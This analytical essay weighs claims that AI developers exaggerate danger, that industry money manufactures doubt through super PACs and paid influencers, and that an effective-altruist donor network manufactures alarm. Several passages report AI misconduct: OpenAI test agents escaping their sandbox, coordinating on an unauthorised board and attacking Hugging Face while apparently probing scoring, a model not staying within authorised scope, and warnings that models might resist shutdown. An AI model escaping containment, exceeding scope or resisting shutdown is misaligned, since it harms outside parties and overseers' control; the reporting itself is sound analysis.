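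The qualification about simplified preparation matters because a model given a short passage of code containing a known flaw has a much easier task than one that must search a whole program. Nobody can tell whether the first model has recognised the flaw unless they also know how often it reports flaws in sound code.

In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport points out that Mythos scored 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark, against 66.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and calls this solid progress rather than a nightmarish leap. The improvement sounds larger when described in terms of the failure rate, which roughly halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%. These figures don't show how much damage the model could do to a real company.

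The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provided better evidence. It ran Mythos through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in later testing. The improvement may be luck, since a rise at least that large would occur nearly one time in five even if the underlying success rate had stayed the same. But even the first result shows that Mythos could link many steps without help, which a benchmark of separate problems doesn't establish.

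AISI's simulation had no active defenders, so Marcus's objection about easy conditions still applies to some extent. Success there doesn't show that the model could get through a well-defended network.

Marcus's later essay, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, discusses a graph from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. Its estimate for Mythos was about 16 hours. Marcus replied that 50% is a low bar, that performance looks much lower at an 80% success rate, and that software tasks are a poor guide to other work. He also warned against assuming that the trend would continue, since a baby that doubles its weight in four months doesn't go on doubling it.

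These are good reasons not to infer that Mythos could replace most workers. METR itself warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. But much of the panic Marcus describes came from people on social media, so it is weak evidence that developers exaggerate. He also accepts that Mythos is "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors".

His point about reliability is weaker for hacking than for ordinary work. An attacker can try again after a failure and may need only one success, so an unreliable model can still be dangerous. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). Real attempts aren't fully independent, and a failure may alert the defenders, so the true figure could be much lower.

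The decision to withhold Mythos is harder to interpret. *Against Credulous AI Hype* quotes the commentator Wiblin, who noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months. A company growing that fast gives up a lot by keeping its best model off the market, but it can also afford to wait. The essay also objects to the alarm on the grounds that better tools for finding flaws should help people fix them, as Anthropic itself argues.

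### Outside confirmation and costly decisions

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that developers invent the danger. During an OpenAI test of their hacking ability, AI agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, which is an unlikely sequence for a publicity stunt.

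The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each published a report on the incident. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Both organisations exist partly because of worries about advanced AI, so a sceptic might discount their interpretation, but the victim's account didn't depend on either organisation.

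The agents in the incident were already taking a hacking test, so they hadn't started hacking unprompted. The incident confirms that developers can lose control of capable agents and that outsiders can be harmed as a result, but it can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

Moonshot, a Chinese competitor that publishes downloadable models, has provided a different sort of confirmation, even though it would gain if people dismissed the danger. In a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company said it had deliberately kept the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro below what it could have achieved. This could be a flattering explanation for trailing the leaders, but in choosing it Moonshot treated the risk as real.

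Developers have also made decisions that cost them money. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

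Such decisions are more persuasive than warnings, though how much more depends on what else the company gains. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid lawsuits or another public embarrassment. It also kept offering other models in the series, including GPT-6.1 Terra, so it kept some of the revenue. But a company that feared lawsuits over a model's behaviour would still be taking the danger seriously.

### What Anthropic tells investors

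Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public, became available on 26 October 2026. Readers can use it to compare what the company tells the public with what it tells prospective investors.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In September he warned that an AI able to direct other agents in taking over the whole internet might be six to 12 months away, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In the S-1, Anthropic acknowledges "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and warns that its models might resist being shut down.

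Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, but the length proves little. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). They have a legal reason to, since disclosing a risk makes it harder for shareholders to sue over it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and downplays the danger "quite a lot". If the company talked about extinction mainly to attract investors, it would be strange to say less about it in a document meant for them. The wording alone can't show whether Anthropic's lawyers removed claims the company couldn't defend, which would suggest exaggeration in public, or whether the company understated the danger because investors dislike it.

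Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which then builds better AI again, as both a danger and an advantage. In the risk section, it warns that models could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". Mowshowitz interprets the same process as the core of Anthropic's business plan. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic says that Claude will eventually discover "compute multipliers", improvements that get more from the same computing power, "entirely by itself". This supports part of the marketing accusation, because the capability Anthropic warns about is also a selling point, but it doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerates the capability.

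Anthropic's claims about its own caution deserve at least as much scrutiny. The company says in its IPO filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" against less careful competitors, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing* reports that safety took roughly 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week, and that the company released a new Opus model 10 days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic won't slow down alone. Critics who speak of "safety theater" are complaining that Anthropic is less cautious than it claims, which is almost the reverse of saying that the danger is invented.

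### Which versions survive

The evidence partly supports the accusation that developers exaggerate the danger as marketing. Developers have issued early warnings, published striking figures without the supporting evidence, and profited from the impression that their systems are powerful. But AISI's tests and the Hugging Face attack show that the hacking danger is not merely a sales pitch. The accusation is strongest where no test exists, as with Amodei's 10 to 25% estimate, because neither he nor his critics can show whether the number is right.

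The argument that warnings of catastrophe distract from AI's present harms has the weakest support, at least as it applies to the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. But a survey of the public can't show whether legislators, who have limited time, hold hearings about superintelligence in place of hearings about working conditions.

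Regulatory capture remains a motive worth watching. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn reports that Amodei responded that Anthropic tries to favour smaller competitors, and that many rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which Anthropic endorsed, fits that description. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes it poor evidence that Anthropic is plotting against start-ups.

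Exemptions for small firms don't fully answer LeCun's concern about downloadable models. Anthropic has a clear commercial reason to fear these models. TechCentral.ie reports that they trail closed models by only about four months on average, and that their share of the text processed on one developer platform, Vercel, rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August. A rule that required every developer to monitor its users would be easy for Anthropic to follow but nearly impossible for a company whose models run on other people's computers. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for such models, which readers can check against what each proposed law would require of them.

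## The case that industry manufactures doubt and fear of China

Other critics accuse the AI industry of hiding danger rather than inventing it. In their account, AI companies and their investors know that the public wants stricter rules, so they copy the tobacco companies by funding doubt about the harm, speaking through groups with neutral names, and keeping legislators arguing while sales grow. Critics say the industry has also added its own argument, that any rule slowing American companies helps China win. Legislators who want safety tests then have to explain why the tests wouldn't help a rival power.

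In Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group that opposes the industry's candidates, says some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks, while paying for a campaign against candidates who would regulate. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 58% of US adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

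### The tobacco comparison

Tobacco companies didn't need to prove that cigarettes were safe, because legislators could delay a decision and smokers could delay quitting as long as the question looked open. In a 1969 memo, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product". The companies circulated independent studies that suited them, paid for their own research, and called for more study before any new rule.

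AI developers don't fit this pattern well, because they have made some of the most alarming statements about AI. No cigarette maker volunteered anything like Amodei's estimate of the risk of extinction. Reuters reports that OpenAI's executives stepped up their calls for federal safety rules in 2026, and that its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House agreement to work with independent auditors. Anthropic has also given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for regulation. The accusation therefore makes more sense against particular investors and executives than against the industry as a whole.

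The evidence of harm also differs. By the mid-1950s researchers could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers, but nobody can make such a comparison for an AI system that doesn't exist yet. People who doubt a forecast of catastrophe may therefore have interpreted limited evidence differently. The comparison with tobacco is fairer for harms that researchers can already measure, such as higher electricity bills, though the Data Center Coalition openly paid for its review of that subject.

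Most of the AI money that reporters have traced went into elections and advertising, not research. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), one of the most detailed statements of the critics' case, compares the industry with cryptocurrency, oil and drug companies. It counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. It argues that this money drowns out everyone else, which could be true even if the donors funded no misleading studies.

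### Leading the Future and its donors

The best-documented campaign belongs to a network called Leading the Future. Its central body is a super PAC, a US political committee that must report its donors but may raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, backed its launch in August 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

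Two political consultants run it. Josh Vlasto, a Democrat, also advises Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that helped unseat Ohio senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Zac Moffatt, a Republican, heads the public relations firm Targeted Victory. They send money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which courts Democrats, and American Mission, which courts Republicans. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that each had received $20 million.

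The network has announced much larger sums than its filings show. Leading the Future reported raising $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS, about half of what its organisers had advertised. By 31 March 2026 the total had reached $75.5 million, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that nearly all of it came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the venture firm's founders, had given $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each. In April the network put its total, including affiliated groups, at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

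Part of the gap may be pledges, which donors can withdraw. The Brockmans later backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI.

Sources conflict on the October totals. Reuters reported on 21 October that Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm had given a combined $50 million. In Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*, the climate news site DeSmog counted $125.79 million in total contributions as of 29 October, including a separate $50 million from the firm. Koltai also puts the total at $125 million.

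A $50 million gift that first appeared in filings in late October would explain the difference, since adding it to the March total gives $125.5 million. But Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tally of election filings that covers the campaign's final weeks, still lists $75.1 million for the super PAC. It's safe to say that Leading the Future raised at least $75 million, and it may well have raised $125 million.

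By the same tally, the network spent $37.3 million on independent expenditures (spending for or against particular candidates) across 50 races. Estimates of its overall spending are higher, presumably because they include other costs. About 78% of the $37.3 million supported candidates, and more was spent on Republicans than on Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million was all spent against Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress.

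Bores lost his primary in June. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, together spent $21.3 million on his race, so the side that favours regulation probably spent more than its opponents. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises data centre construction.

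OpenAI's connection with the network is disputed. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, advised on setting up the network. Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's advocacy arm, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company has given any money, and OpenAI describes the Brockmans' gift as personal. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president, in which case his remark was careless but not an admission that the company gave money.

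### Advertisements about other things

Much of the election money went to ads that don't mention AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the network had paid for one ad praising a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Groups that Public First supports ran similar ads for candidates of both parties.

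The network chose this approach deliberately. The Los Angeles Times explains that cryptocurrency donors found in 2024 that they did better by talking about whatever mattered to voters than by talking about their own industry. It's hard to see how an ad like this could manufacture doubt about the dangers of AI, because it contains no claims about AI.

It may still influence legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, says the network wanted to "intimidate" politicians into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The $8.2 million spent against Bores fits her theory, because other legislators could see what happened to someone who wrote a safety bill. But this would be pressure rather than persuasion, and showing that it worked would require evidence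 that legislators had dropped or weakened bills because of it, which Haworth's remark doesn't provide.

### Paid videos and false identities

The network's advocacy arm, Build American AI, comes closer to what the critics describe. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of US non-profit that can campaign on issues without disclosing its donors. When the group launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the group planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. Moffatt and Vlasto promised to "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups".

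In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that a marketing agency working for Build American AI was offering creators, including her, money to talk about China, and was supplying sample scripts. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* recounts that the agency, SM4, pitched deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. An SM4 employee said the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists jobs, data privacy and national security as the suggested themes.

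These themes aren't false, but two of them apply just as well to American products, which can also collect a family's private information or replace a worker. A viewer who hears about those dangers only in connection with China hears only part of the truth. The campaign is also hard to classify as playing down AI risk, because it spread fear of Chinese AI.

Some of the network's contractors went further and disguised who was speaking. In April 2026 a "Michael Chen" emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, to ask him to comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen would accept only written answers. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, could find no such reporter. In Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, he described the site as full of AI-written articles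 attacking the industry's critics and linked it to Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory. Leading the Future replied that an outside contractor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract.

Johnston and Lorenz then connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X that seemed to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI. "John Doomer" posed as one of those people and posted violent messages, including a picture of an assault rifle in reply to a warning about AI. Figures associated with the super PAC had blamed that kind of language for an attack on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In June, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind multiple anonymous accounts that Johnston and Lorenz had exposed.

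The John Doomer account made people who worry about AI look dangerous, which gave others a reason to ignore them without considering what they say. It didn't argue that AI is safe or cite any study. Days before the admission, OpenAI had said that groups campaigning on AI should not use "tactics like astroturfing", which means disguising a paid campaign as spontaneous public opinion.

### What the law requires the network to disclose

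US law treats these activities very differently, so the public can learn a lot about some of them and almost nothing about others.

| Activity | What the public can find out | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC advertising | Donors, sums and direct payees, from election filings | Donations made just before a vote, until after it; anyone a payee pays in turn |
| Television advertising by a 501(c)(4) | Stations, dates and prices, from broadcasting records | Donors |
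| Videos by paid creators | Mostly what the creator or agency reveals | Sponsor, fee and script |
| Anonymous accounts and websites | What investigators manage to trace | Everything else |

Even the super PAC filings have gaps. If a committee pays a company that then pays somebody else, the filing may show only the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to a request for comment.

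Timing can also hide donors. A super PAC called Building the Future, a late addition to the network, began running ads in mid-October. On 1 December, Transformer listed $2.51 million of spending by the group, all in support of Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Transformer's figures for donations to the group still ended at 30 September, when the group had reported raising nothing. Anyone who relied on those figures could not have found out who paid for the ads before voting.

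Build American AI's own funding is harder to trace. The advocacy group had about $50 million in hand in August 2026, and NOTUS reports that Leading the Future gave it $5 million in 2025. Leading the Future could have given more in 2026, but Koltai puts its total disbursements at about $52 million, and $40 million of that went to Think Big and American Mission, which leaves at most $12 million for everything else. So at least $38 million of Build American AI's money seems to have come from other donors, and the law doesn't require the group to name them.

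The Federal Trade Commission expects people to disclose payment when they promote a product, but a video about China's ambitions may not promote one. Election law is mostly about candidates, and a creator can discuss China without mentioning any. It can therefore be legal not to disclose payment for a political message, even when it would be illegal for a shampoo advertisement. The creator could still tell viewers that the post is paid, which would prevent a false impression without depriving them of anything.

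### Selling data centres

In August 2026 Build American AI announced a campaign in favour of data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* reports that the plans covered advertising, local organising and research. The research is worth watching because it most resembles the tobacco method. Readers of the resulting studies may want to check whether they name the group, and whether the group also published studies with results unfavourable to its case.

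DeSmog found orders for television airtime for the ads worth at least $2.5 million in Ohio, $1.5 million in Wisconsin and $1.1 million in Kansas between 7 September and 24 October. One of the ads claimed that data centres had brought Ohio more than $40 billion in investment and created over 95,000 jobs.

The ad's claim works out to one job for every $421,000 invested, which is a lot of jobs for buildings that need few people to run them. Its examples are electricians, engineers and manufacturers, so the number probably includes construction workers and suppliers whose jobs may end once the buildings are finished. Counted that way, the number could be accurate and still mislead a town that expects permanent work. A useful figure would separate temporary from permanent jobs and subtract the jobs that the same investment or tax breaks would have created elsewhere.

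The ads also changed the subject to jobs instead of rebutting the complaint about electricity bills, at least in the passages DeSmog quotes. Republican strategists had proposed something similar in mid-August, after Sherrod Brown, now trying to return to the Senate, attacked his opponent as "the face of data centers in Ohio". They wrote in a memo, which Truthdig quotes, that companies "have to fix how Ohioans see them". The similarity is evidence of a shared aim, but not that the strategists directed the ads, because any public relations adviser might have suggested the same thing.

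### Does regulation help China?

The network doesn't usually go as far as claiming that any rule hands China victory, which is how critics paraphrase its argument. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told the Los Angeles Times that it supports "a smart national regulatory framework", and Build American AI praised Texas for making data centres pay for what they consume. But a warning about China that doesn't specify which rules would be harmful, or how harmful, can in practice work against every rule.

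The argument holds only if the rule slows American developers, the delay is large compared with their lead, and Chinese developers keep going at full speed. Suppose that American companies are four months ahead, roughly the average gap between closed models and downloadable ones, many of which are Chinese. If a new law adds three weeks of testing before a release, and the developer trains its next model in the meantime, the lead falls from about 17 weeks to 14 and stays there. If instead work on each model has to wait for the previous release, four releases in a year add up to 12 weeks of delay, and the lead falls to about five weeks. The effect on the lead therefore depends mainly on whether testing holds up the next model, which depends on how the particular law is written.

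There is some evidence on the other two points. OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident suggests that a leading developer can accept a delay that long without a law requiring it. Moonshot's statement that it limited its model's hacking ability is a reason not to assume that Chinese companies never slow down, though it doesn't show that they would follow American safety rules.

Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* makes a more concrete argument, that the US could lose the AI race with China by failing to build enough data centres and power stations, even if its engineers stay ahead. Computing power does limit what developers can train, and a state-wide ban on data centres delays construction, unlike a reporting requirement. But the article's main economic example is an imagined cluster of chip factories that moves to Malaysia after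 a local dispute. An American town would lose jobs, but the move wouldn't obviously help China.

The network's later endorsements also count against the sweeping claim that AI safety laws would give China the lead. Transformer reports that Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions to defeat its author, and that Build American AI endorsed Illinois's AI safety bill, SB 315. The Illinois endorsement carried little risk, though, because Build American AI waited until the legislature had passed the bill.

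Supporters of regulation talk about China too. *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* (Gold, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, it said that good policy would "keep America ahead in the AI race". Anthropic meant this to include keeping critical technology away from America's adversaries, which would also restrict some of the company's competitors.

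### The industry's answer

The industry's best reply starts with the cost of compliance, which is the same whatever the motives of the people who raise it. Much of that cost is fixed. If a law requires $1 million of legal work and testing a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company earning $10 million and 0.01% for one earning $10 billion. Investors in start-ups therefore have a respectable reason to object as well as a financial one. Legislators can answer part of the objection by exempting small companies, as California did in its 2025 law, but a start-up that grows will eventually cross the threshold.

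Conflicting state laws make this worse. A developer sells the same model in every state, so if two states define a dangerous model differently or set different deadlines for reporting an accident, it has to satisfy both. One federal standard would be simpler and could also be strict, so a developer can want uniform rules without wanting weak ones.

But the industry hasn't always asked for a federal rule in exchange. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported a proposal to stop states from passing their own AI regulations for 10 years, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, and the Senate removed it after opposition from both parties. Trump later signed an executive order against state laws in favour of a national policy, but Gold wrote in February 2026 that he had yet to establish one. Blocking state laws before a federal one exists leaves companies with very few rules, so critics have good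 reason to be suspicious when a campaign asks to block state laws but is vague about the federal law that would replace them.

The industry can also point out that open political spending is legal. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, companies and individuals have been able to spend unlimited sums on independent campaigning, and the Campaign Legal Center objects to the decision itself. Leading the Future reports its donors, so the contributions from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans are public. People who believe a bill would do harm are entitled to spend their own money saying so. This is a good defence of the super PAC's signed advertisements, but it doesn't justify using a fictitious reporter or a false activist with a rifle.

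OpenAI has moved further towards supporting regulation since employees complained about its ties to the network. It dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and said that SB 315, the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 could be the basis for federal law. Leading the Future's endorsements moved the same way, either because the group changed its mind or because it was responding to one important donor. Andreessen Horowitz doesn't seem to have changed course with them. It funds both Leading the Future, which endorsed New York's RAISE Act, and the American Innovators Network, which opposed that law and SB 315.

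## The case that a donor network manufactures alarm

Opponents of AI regulation argue that a few rich donors fund the researchers who describe the danger, the evaluators who test for it, the fellows who explain it to legislators, the campaigners who demand action and some of the journalists who cover it. The opponents say these people then cite one another, which makes a single view look to the public like agreement among many independent experts.

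Most of these donors have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its followers believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that few causes matter more than preventing it. The best-known donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who give largely through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

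In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown in AI development. A month earlier, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) had described a "reinforcing system" in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, philanthropists subsidise the journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power.

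The foundation campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, and one of its main examples, Aviv Ovadya, doesn't fit the alleged donor network well. In 2021 he suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Donald Trump's posts, and two years later he advised an OpenAI grant programme on involving the public in setting rules for AI. The foundation links him to the National Endowment for Democracy and the German Marshall Fund, not to effective altruist donors. His career may trouble people who care about who decides what chatbots can say, but it isn't evidence that anybody exaggerated a danger.

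### Fellows in Congress

The accusation became prominent in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The three senators who worked most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

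Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Politico counted larger sums for the think tanks, with $97 million in two grants to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and $15.5 million to RAND in the spring of 2023.

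Fortune (2023) described this as covert influence, which is only partly fair. Politico found many of the fellows' names and jobs on Horizon's own website, and other groups pay for congressional fellows too, as US law allows. But Horizon's director didn't answer when asked how much of its current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, also circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. He claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND said the plan wasn't final.

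Open Philanthropy and Horizon said they didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued a range of views. The donors could influence policy without instructing the fellows, because offices with few technical staff tend to rely on whoever is available.

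Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that the fellows would distract from present harms such as bias, and that they would help large companies by promoting licensing. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which made the second concern somewhat more plausible. But he promised to put any returns into philanthropy, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, publicly opposed licensing.

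### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The Stanford Review's main evidence is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed it, including Amodei. A copy of the list saved on launch day in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories.

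The Stanford Review wrongly says that the letter called on the government to slow AI down and that employees of each leading US developer signed it. The full text, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in case the world needs them. The Decoder confirms that the letter doesn't call for a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories "don't want a pause". Mowshowitz also notes that xAI was conspicuously missing from the list.

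Supporters of a slowdown blur the same distinction. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* says that "The people building AI want to slow down." Mowshowitz quotes a count that puts the signatories at about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of the signatories said they didn't want AI development to stop.

The Stanford Review connects the letter to effective altruism through funding, jobs, old associations and timing. The funding link is real but limited. Two non-profits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, gave the letter organisational support, and the newspaper says Encode names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among its funders. Both funders also support other AI safety work. A grant to an organisation that later helps with a letter doesn't show that the funder asked for the letter or even knew about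 it.

The newspaper links Guidelight to the donor network through the careers of Guidelight's leaders. Page Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025, and Longview had received $17.9 million from a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. But FTX collapsed in November 2022, so the fund must have promised the money before Hedley took the job. His colleague Steven Adler gave money to a political committee that the newspaper traces back to Anthropic. That donation shows what Adler supports, but it doesn't show that the committee paid him.

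Much of the remaining evidence consists of accounts on an effective altruism forum, a 2016 conference talk, marriages and shared housing. It shows that many of these people have known one another for years, which they would probably not dispute.

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his statement on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, but within 15 minutes three accounts had reposted the statement, including those of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI forecast *AI 2027*.

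Coxon had clearly planned the publicity with the newspaper, as people who go public about an employer often do. Calvin and Kokotajlo may have known in advance, or may have found the statement after reading the interview. Either way, planning an announcement doesn't make its contents false. Kim notes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon left before his stock options vested. The newspaper would need messages or payments connecting Coxon to a donor network to show that the network ran the episode.

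The signatures can support either explanation. Anthropic, the company with the closest personal ties to effective altruism, supplied nearly half of them, and 9.8% of its staff signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. But it was also unusually safe for Anthropic employees to sign, since their chief executive had done so, and more than half of the signatories worked for other companies.

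Effective altruists also disagree about tactics. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the host asked whether there was a "grand EA media comms conspiracy" behind the September publicity. In response, the writer Jasmine Sun described long arguments among effective altruists about whether to work with the senator Bernie Sanders or appear with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. She thought anger about data centres had merged with worries about AI safety, which she hadn't been sure would happen.

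### Who evaluates the evaluators?

METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, are also part of the alleged network. The Stanford Review lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among Redwood's largest donors. Donors with strong views about AI could encourage investigators to interpret an ambiguous log in the more frightening way. However, Hugging Face had reported the attack independently.

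On its donation page, METR says it cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. Its head, Beth Barnes, has written elsewhere that METR was open to such gifts within limits, and that the companies give it free access to their models. METR may have changed its rule in between. It probably depends more on the access than on donations, since an evaluator can replace a donor more easily than it can replace OpenAI. That dependence gives METR a reason to avoid offending the companies, which would tend to make its reports milder.

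### Public First and its undisclosed donors

Public First Action is the main campaign group for stricter regulation. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded it in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. As a 501(c)(4), it doesn't have to name its donors. It has three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which supports both.

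Anthropic (2026) has disclosed two gifts of $20 million to Public First Action. It says it was "trying to raise the salience of this urgent policy debate", so it is openly paying to increase public attention to AI policy. It also says that the group can't use either gift to influence elections. But a restricted gift can still help with elections indirectly, because a group with funding for its educational work can spend more of its other money on candidates. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs.

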